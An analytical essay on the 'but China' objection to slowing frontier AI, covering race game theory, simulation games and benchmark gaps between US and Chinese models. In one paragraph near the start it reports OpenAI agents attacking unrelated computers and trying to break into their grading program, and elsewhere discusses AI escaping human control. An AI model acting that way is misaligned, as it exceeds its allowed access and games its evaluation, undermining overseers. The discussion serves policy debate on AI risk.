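# The "but China" objection to slowing AI, and whether China's government can be persuaded of catastrophic risk

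## What the objection says and what it assumes

The "but China" objection to slowing AI is that if the United States and its allies hold back, developers in China will carry on, so holding back will achieve nothing or do harm. The argument was already common in spring 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) called "But China!" the objection he heard most loudly. By September 2026, several heads of AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, responded with much the same objection.

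The debate is about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind. Building one requires compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers use compute to train a model and then to run it for users. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. This is why the debate so often involves export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

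Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general, so official mentions may refer to much more ordinary systems.) Tegmark repeats an old argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at all such tasks could design an even better one, and progress could escape its makers' control. The fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the outcome depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

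Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI one day kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. A mild early sign of it came in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. OpenAI contained those agents.

### Pointless, dangerous or costly

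Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or forgoing the development of more capable AI. People who answer "but China" object to it on three grounds, and often switch between them without noticing.

Some say that restraint is pointless because China will build the dangerous system anyway. Robert Wright's *Fear not the Chinese bots* (2023) quotes a Microsoft executive who did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down just because Americans had decided to. People who make this objection can accept that AI might kill everyone. They claim only that Western restraint would not prevent it and might leave the work to less careful people.

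According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson told journalists that under a moratorium the United States would lose its "edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. Many others share his concern. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI, and that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the newly inaugurated Donald Trump that America must win the "AI War".

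Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch, in *AI Race*, worked this danger out in more detail after the 2023 letter. They separate definite races, which have a finish line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, such as the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914. In an indefinite race, a loser can always recover, and the aim is never to be behind. They think AI is an indefinite race. If China got economically transformative AI first, its output could pull away from America's, and industrial output decided the Second World War. They think even a brief Chinese advantage would be dangerous, because Xi Jinping might expect to lose it and move against Taiwan before he did.

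That picture doesn't fit well with how American officials talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", which suggests that the race can be won permanently. If Prasad and Welch are right that a laggard can recover, losing a few months is a serious but temporary military risk. They also allow an exception, saying the United States should extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming".

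Amodei, who favours slowing down, holds the mildest version of the objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that democracies can slow only by as much as they are ahead, since beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them. On this view, if the United States gives up a month of its lead now, it cannot use that month later, when the models may be more dangerous. But nobody has said how much lead would be enough, so this version can postpone restraint indefinitely. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down how large it should be, and none of them had a clear answer.

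### Who stops, and what stops

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satire by the blogger Scott Alexander, mocks the confusion between a unilateral pause, which one country makes alone, and a mutual pause, which rivals make together. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that each side could inspect and enforce. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally, because China would destroy it. The supporter asks in turn whether the real worry is that China would refuse, that it would sign and then cheat, that the world would lose the benefits of AI, or that it would lose the chatbots it already has. Each time the opponent repeats that pausing alone would be foolish, until the supporter gives up.

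The public record largely supports Alexander. The campaign group PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of protests, wants a conditional pause among companies, then one between the United States and China, then an international one, and points out that the US would not pause alone at any step.

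Still, the satire leaves out the opponent's stronger arguments. A more careful opponent would say that Western campaigners can lobby Congress but can hardly lobby the Politburo, so a movement that asks for a treaty may end up with only a national law. Some writers now recommend that the United States act alone, though they want a slowdown rather than a halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the US may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's advantage in compute would let it slow down without losing its lead. The objection to unilateral restraint is a fair one to raise against proposals like these.

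It also matters what would stop. Under a full pause, companies would stop training more capable models, but people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini just as they do today, as Luisa Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Pacing is a weaker measure, which Parrack defines as running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI.

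Ordinary safety rules are much less demanding still. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) reviews the leading American bills of the time, which would require the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He estimates that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that its next big training run might cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure nearer 1%. Further rules requiring outside audits and chips whose location governments can verify might add another 1%. He estimates that America has ten times China's compute, so if training cost 2% more, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. These are one writer's rough numbers,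 but even if the rules cost five times as much, or 10%, the ratio would still be about nine to one.

The objection has much more force against a pause than against a reporting rule, but politicians use it against both. J. Kim Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports Johnson's warning that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has also opposed attempts by US states to regulate frontier AI, out of concern that overregulation would discourage development.

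The LessWrong post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* splits the objection into two questions: how much would a rule slow American developers relative to foreign ones, and how bad would that be? Strict limits on large training runs might slow American developers a lot. Incident reporting and clearer liability need not slow them at all, and limits on sharing research or model weights would hold back foreign developers more than American ones. The post was first titled *"But China": Some cruxes for some domestic AI regulation*, but its author dropped the phrase after a reader complained that it turned China into a retort, when anyone designing a regulation ought to have considered China from the start. "China" here can stand for any foreign state, and international coordination mostly removes the problem. The author guessed that Washington should avoid slowing the leading companies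 much, but would change that view given evidence that foreign laboratories were further behind, or the leading companies less safe, than the author supposed.

### Four claims about China

Behind all the versions stand some or all of these premises:

1. Chinese developers can reach the frontier alone.
2. They would continue if the West stopped.
3. Nobody could persuade Beijing to hold back.
4. Nobody could check whether the parties were keeping an agreement.

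An objector to unilateral restraint has to show that Chinese developers are both able and willing to continue developing AI. If the proposal is for mutual restraint, the objector must also show either that Beijing would refuse a deal or that it could cheat without being detected. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a more pessimistic version, in which a pause is feasible in principle but does not last because each country is desperately afraid of falling behind the other.

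The versions of the objection assume different levels of Chinese ability. If restraint is to be pointless, Chinese companies must be able to build the dangerous system without a more advanced American model to learn from. For restraint to be dangerous, they must also get ahead, while for it to be costly, they need only gain some ground. It is far from obvious that they could build the system without an American lead, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who may slow down when the leader does.

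The dangerous version also assumes, though its holders rarely say so, that a lead in models turns into power over other countries. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why it should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy and alliances. The costly version has an unstated premise too, that whoever builds up a lead will eventually use it to proceed more cautiously.

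### The reply

China's leaders have the same interest in survival as everyone else, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would not spare them. They can learn this from evidence, as they could learn that an asteroid was approaching.

Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" that neither side wins. This reply challenges the premise that nobody could persuade Beijing, and it works best against those who call restraint pointless, because they already grant that the system would be deadly, and it would be deadly in Beijing too. It is weaker against Johnson and Andreessen, who worry that China will win and stay in charge of what it has built. Bauschard answers them that an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant may not remain under American control either. Wright argues that, even without superintelligence, America would lose the rivalry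 by racing if careless development threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable.

The reply does not address two of the premises, because a shared interest in survival is not evidence of how far Chinese companies could get by themselves or whether inspectors could catch cheating. It also only partly addresses persuasion. A government may believe in the danger and still race, because it expects its rival to race or because it trusts its own engineers to keep control. Whether Beijing believes in the danger, whether it would act on that belief, and whether anyone could verify what it did are separate questions, and a yes to one is weak evidence of a yes to the others.

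### Which evidence bears on which premise

Much of what people cite about Chinese AI doesn't bear on any of the four premises. Qian describes a "but China" bundle that mixes talent, electricity and data with commercial success, the spread of AI through the economy and the popularity of Chinese models that anyone can download. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips, and electricity cannot replace them.

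| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | A finding that would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese developers can reach the frontier alone | Measured gaps between models, counts of chips, studies of distillation | Chinese progress slows when American progress does |
| They would continue if the West stopped | Chinese regulation, state spending, what companies do with risky models | Beijing or a Chinese company delays a strong model on safety grounds, at a real cost |
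| Nobody could persuade Beijing | Official texts, surveys and testimony, responses to earlier shared dangers, the record of talks | Leaders change policy after seeing evidence of danger |
| Nobody could check an agreement | Technical studies of monitoring, the history of arms control | Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run in time to respond |

Formal models of a race cannot establish any of these premises, but they can show how much depends on each.

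## What models and simulations of a race show

### Two countries and a catastrophe

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one country builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, that country scores +10 and the other scores −10. If the system escapes control, both score −100. The units are arbitrary. The important assumption is that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing.

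The chance of catastrophe is p if only one country builds and q if both race. Rivals in a hurry may skimp on safety, so q may be larger than p. A country that races while its rival holds back expects a payoff of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is better than 0 only if p is below 10/110, about 9%. The country that holds back expects −10(1 − p) − 100p, or −10 − 90p. If both race and each is equally likely to win, the payoffs from winning and losing cancel out, and each expects −100q.

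Different values of p and q produce different games. Mutual restraint is worth 0 in all of them.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = q = 5% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = q = 20% | −12 | −28 | −20 | Assurance game |
| p = 20%, q = 35% | −12 | −28 | −35 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At 5%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Against a restrained rival it gets +4.5 instead of 0, and against a racing rival it gets −5 instead of −14.5. So both race and get −5, though both would get 0 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a race is inevitable usually have something like it in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing in this form before arguing against it. They identify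 four assumptions behind it: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be.

At 20%, neither country wants to race alone, because it would lose 12 points. But if its rival is going to race anyway, a country gets −20 by racing and −28 by holding back. Each prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to hold back too, which makes this an assurance game. The result can be mutual restraint or a mutual race, depending on whether the countries trust each other to hold back.

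Holding back can make sense without complete trust. With a 20% risk, it is the better choice as long as the rival is less than 60% likely to race. With a 10% risk, the rival must be less than 10% likely to race. So when the danger is just large enough to remove the temptation to build alone, it supports restraint only between countries that are nearly sure the other will hold back.

Restraint can also be the better choice even when the rival races. If p is 20%, this is true once q passes 28%. The result depends less on how deadly the technology is than on how much deadlier a second racer makes it. If a second racer adds no danger, so that p = q, a country should match a racing rival at any risk short of certainty, because staying out makes nobody safer. The case for unilateral restraint therefore needs evidence that a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely, or that the rival will slow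 down in response.

If Washington thinks the risk is 20% and Beijing thinks it is 5%, however many countries race, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington knows this and races too, because it expects −20 from racing and −28 from holding back. Here the "but China" objection is correct, even though Washington takes the danger seriously and may be right about it. The objection holds until Beijing's estimate passes about 9%, at which point Beijing no longer wants to build alone and mutual restraint can last without enforcement. So a great deal depends on whether anyone can persuade Beijing that the risk is higher. An estimate just above 9% would not be enough in practice, though, because Beijing would then hold back only if it were almost certain that Washington was doing the same.

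A race could also be avoided without persuading Beijing. Even if Beijing put the risk at 5%, it would prefer an enforceable agreement to a mutual race, because its payoff would be 0 rather than −5. But it would break the agreement if it could do so undetected, so inspection would have to be much stricter than if it were convinced of the risk.

### What the example leaves out

This result depends heavily on the assumption that both sides are equally likely to win. If a country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, then at a 5% risk it expects +0.7 from a mutual race and would rather race than sign a deal. Both countries could be this confident at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so rivals will probably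 reach different conclusions about who is ahead. An agreement becomes less appealing to both sides as each overrates its chances more.

The example also treats the choice as a single, all-or-nothing decision, but real governments can slow down a little, watch what happens and respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and argue that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent races. If American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, an American who treats China's choice as fixed is making a mistake. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the mistake would be a serious one, but no model can show whether they are right about China's conduct.

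Some omissions bias the example towards restraint. It includes no value for what AI could do for medicine or economic growth, so delay has no downside. It also leaves out the possibility that safety research depends on having advanced models to study, and perhaps to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety work, and a pause might improve safety less than its supporters expect.

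Finally, neither country acts as a single player. American companies race each other as well as China, and governments change. A third country could also build the system while the two main rivals hold back.

### Where the extra danger comes from

The example assumes the gap between p and q, which determines whether a country should hold back against a racing rival. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps explain that gap.

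In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

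A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. The maximum skill μ also measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, a team gains little by neglecting safety, since differences in skill will probably decide the race.

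Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of disaster when the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the two effects balance. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(en), or on full safety if that number is 1 or more.

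The results depend on what the teams know. With μ = 2, so that skill can count for up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

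Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger. More teams generally increase it, with exceptions when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Knowing rivals' skill has a surprising effect, making a team careful if it is far ahead but willing to take large risks if a rival is close behind. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader runs a 70% risk of disaster if its lead is 0.3 and a 40% risk if its lead is 0.6.

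This partly supports people who want America to build a larger lead before slowing down, because in the model a lead makes a team more cautious. It also complicates the case for measuring the race more precisely, since two countries that discover they are nearly level may both become more reckless. However, full information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is about 67% if both teams know each other's skill and their own, 78% if each knows only its own, and 50% if neither knows either.

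Secrecy isn't necessarily good policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build. The parties to an agreement would also need to know whether a rival is building a dangerous system at all, which is different from knowing how close it is to finishing.

In the model, the most skilled team wins however much the teams know, just as it would if everyone took full precautions, so cutting corners only makes the winner's AI more likely to fail. Every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are but takes them anyway. Convincing Beijing that AI could kill everyone might therefore not be enough to stop a race if it still feared losing one.

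No team in the model can stay out of the race, so the model cannot show whether mutual restraint would last. Teams also choose their safety level precisely, although nobody today can say what level a given set of precautions provides. The percentages depend on μ and e, which nobody has measured for the United States and China, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

### The Manhattan trap

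In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own assumptions that a race to acquire it would defeat its own purpose. Those assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

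One consequence is a danger of war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, Beijing has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the conflict small. America could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- China doesn't realise what is at stake. But then it isn't racing, and America has no reason to race either.
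- America hides how far it has got. This is unlikely to work, given the energy, construction and staff that the project would need.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and there is no spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, America's lead disappears, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

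If the project survives all that, its makers may lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions make this likelier and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Being first would bring such an advantage only if AI improved extremely quickly, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. That speed would also leave engineers less time to check whether their methods of control still worked.

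Even if engineers kept control of an AI system that could overpower China, the people directing it could also use it to overpower Congress, the courts and voters. That would make a coup easier for a company, a project leader or part of the security services, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it beat its authoritarian rival. The public would have had no say in how the project worked, because it would be fast and secret.

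Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game, in which both countries would rather hold back together than race, and each would race only if it expected the other to. An agreement to hold back could then work even if inspection were far from perfect, because neither side would want to cheat unless it thought the other was cheating.

Katzke and Futerman assume too quickly that any non-negligible risk of these dangers is enough to make both countries prefer not to build. In the worked example, a 5% risk of human extinction, which is hardly negligible, makes both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each would still most like to build alone. That temptation goes away only when the danger is large compared with the prize. Their best answer would be that the risks of war and of a coup add to the risk of losing control, so the total may well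 pass 9%. That is plausible, but a government that trusts its own engineers and generals could disagree.

The argument also applies to a fairly narrow set of views. Most of it doesn't apply to Prasad and Welch, who don't assume a decisive advantage and expect an indefinite race in which losers can recover. The argument assumes that both governments understand the danger, but whether Beijing does is part of the debate.

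### Does the objection make sense in a suicide race?

Tegmark has written that he has not heard a version of the "but China" objection that makes any sense to someone who thinks the contest is a suicide race rather than a traditional arms race. He adds that people who raise the objection usually also dismiss the risk of extinction.

In the worked example, a suicide race is one in which p and q are close to 100%, so everybody gets −100 whoever builds the system. China's racing therefore gives America no reason to race. This is consistent with Tegmark's remark about the people he argues with, since somebody who puts the risk at 2% is in a prisoner's dilemma and has good reason to worry about what China will do. Much of the disagreement about China comes from different estimates of p.

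He overstates his case in two ways. First, if the system is certain to kill everyone, one side stopping alone saves no one, so people who call unilateral restraint pointless are still right, but they no longer have a reason to race instead of seeking a treaty. Second, the objection makes some sense across a wide range of risk between 9% and near certainty. A person who sincerely believes in a 20% chance of extinction still does better by racing against a committed racer, unless the second racer adds at least 8 percentage points of danger.

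Another reply to Tegmark is that a dictatorship armed with superintelligence might be as permanent as extinction, and some people think it is likelier than loss of control. But a lasting human dictatorship requires humans to keep control of their AI, so its probability is the chance that they do multiplied by the chance that dictatorship follows. Two people who agree about authoritarian governments can therefore disagree about which danger is larger. Suppose both think a controlled superintelligence would lead to permanent dictatorship 60% of the time. If one thinks control is 90% likely, the chance of dictatorship is 54% and the chance of losing control is 10%. If the other thinks control is 20% likely, the chances are 12% and 80%.

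The choice also depends on how bad the dictatorship would be. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If that government thinks Chinese dominance is just as bad as loss of control, it will build and accept a 10% risk to human survival. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

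In the worked example, suppose losing is worth −100, the same as a catastrophe. Racing is then the better choice against a rival that races, whatever the risk, short of certainty. But racing against a China that is holding back still gives −12 when the risk is 20%. So however terrible a Chinese victory would be, it is a reason to race only if China is likely enough to race. Restraint now requires more trust, because the chance that China will race has to be below about 21%, rather than 60%.

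Tegmark answers that even someone who fears dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build a system that nobody knows how to control. He thinks both powers could develop AI tools they can control, while nuclear weapons continue to deter each from trying to conquer the other. This is reasonable if governments can tell a controllable tool from a dangerous system. But a safe tool may still help someone build a dangerous system, so governments would also have to restrict how people use the tools.

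### How bad a Chinese lead would be

The people most afraid of a Chinese lead expect it to be permanent, and they fear Beijing would use it to spread censorship, surveillance and one-party rule across the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecasts have reportedly been influential in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

All this holds only if a lead in AI brings overwhelming power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if it doesn't, losing is much less frightening, because the winner couldn't dominate all the other countries combined, and they might eventually catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, a Chinese lead would be a serious loss but probably far less bad than extinction.

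The comparison also depends on how good an American victory would be. In the worked example, a country is tempted to build alone when the risk, p, is below W/(W + 100), where W is the value of winning. If winning brings cures and wealth worth +50, the country is tempted at any risk below 33%. If an American victory would mostly give lasting power to whichever president or company was in charge, it might be worth only +2 to ordinary Americans, and a 2% risk would be too high for them. That president or company might value winning more and accept a higher risk.

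Chinese leaders have to make the same comparison in reverse. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei had called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoken of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such talk makes mutual restraint harder for both sides, because a Chinese leader who takes it seriously will regard losing as a disaster and will want to be very sure that America is holding back before doing the same.

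People who live in democracies can reasonably prefer that a democracy lead. But that preference justifies racing only when the rival can't be trusted to stop and the risk from racing isn't too high, so its strength matters less than people who raise the objection assume.

### When people play the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of powerful AI. Three of the game's designers ran these sessions, which totaled almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

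A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then simultaneously commit to policy actions and research spending, which they can keep secret. A facilitator works out the consequences. If a team deploys "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

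Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how many games ended well or badly, but they describe patterns that kept coming back:

- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn.
- In quite a few games, the country that was behind attacked the one in front to stop it. In a few, somebody used nuclear weapons.
- In about a third of the most recent games, China's need for chips led it to invade Taiwan and seize the factories there.
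- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party tried to cheat.
- No team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

Games went better when governments recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns. It also tended to help if they stopped development before human-level AI, to give researchers time to check that it was safe. Negotiations in the last turns usually failed.

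The teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as the teams playing America, and were more consistent, partly because American policy could change after an election. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They came to think that superintelligence would probably go well only if democracies and non-democracies first guaranteed each other's survival. The worked example supports this view, because the two sides need much less trust to hold back if a guarantee raises the value of losing from −100 to −10. The facilitators admit that it would be difficult to make the winner keep its promise afterwards.

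These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. The same people designed the game, ran it, interpreted the results and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest. Some of the findings also come partly from the rules. When countries sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it wants to cheat and says how easy that would be, which helps explain why someone usually says yes. The games also don't independently confirm *The Manhattan Trap*, because Katzke and Futerman cite them there as evidence that a country falling behind might attack.

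The role-playing games are more useful as evidence about how well-informed people behave under pressure. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk or work on it. Players who knew about the danger still raced when their role gave them a reason to, much like the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. But players may take risks that a real president would not, because nobody dies in a role-playing game.

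The findings about China deserve the least confidence, because the careful Chinese government in these games is largely one that Europeans and Americans imagined. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that many players were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

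## How close Chinese developers are, and what slowing would cost

As Amodei argues, how much the United States can safely slow down without China depends on how far ahead it is. Most recent measurements put the best Chinese models four to ten months behind the best American ones, and much of the difference between these estimates comes from which tests were used.

### The measured lag

American companies have built every top-scoring model since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, the research institute that produces the index. Researchers measure the lag by counting the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the earliest American model that did equally well on the same tests.

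Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on the developer's own systems. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This comparison only roughly measures China's lag, because OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, but their error ranges overlap.

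*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, the only skill it covers. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, did about as well as American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

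AISI then tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range suggests. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

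AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), estimated a larger gap, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. It based this on the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a statistical method from exam research that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind.

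The model did worst on tests that are hard to practise for. It scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, close to GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% on an unpublished programming test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% on a set of mostly secret abstract puzzles, compared with 79%. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, though it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

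The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. According to the LessWrong analysis, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months by which open models lagged in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, for GLM-5.2's successor.

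Claims that China has suddenly caught up have so far looked weaker after independent testing. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI tested K3 together, it was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking.

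### Following the frontier and pushing it

All these lags are measured against past models. If GLM-5.2 equals a model from four months ago, Chinese developers won't necessarily match today's best model in four months. AISI warns about this for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded. On another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 level with an American model only 3.4 months older, at 51 points, while the best closed model already had 60.

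The more important question for the "but China" objection is how fast Chinese companies could advance with nobody ahead of them. Their lag on benchmarks probably makes them look more capable of this than they are, because a company can train a model to reproduce another's answers without having done the experiments that made those answers possible. Developers also train, sometimes inadvertently, on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and the LessWrong analysts suspect that the gap on real work is larger than even the private tests show.

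Other errors can make Chinese models look further behind than they are. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI had access to some of the supposedly private mathematics questions, which may have inflated American scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

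A lag caused by a shortage of chips is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers know. With enough chips, they might close the gap faster than its size suggests. So taking the lead is probably harder for China under present conditions than the lag suggests, but it may be easier if those conditions change.

### The gap in chips

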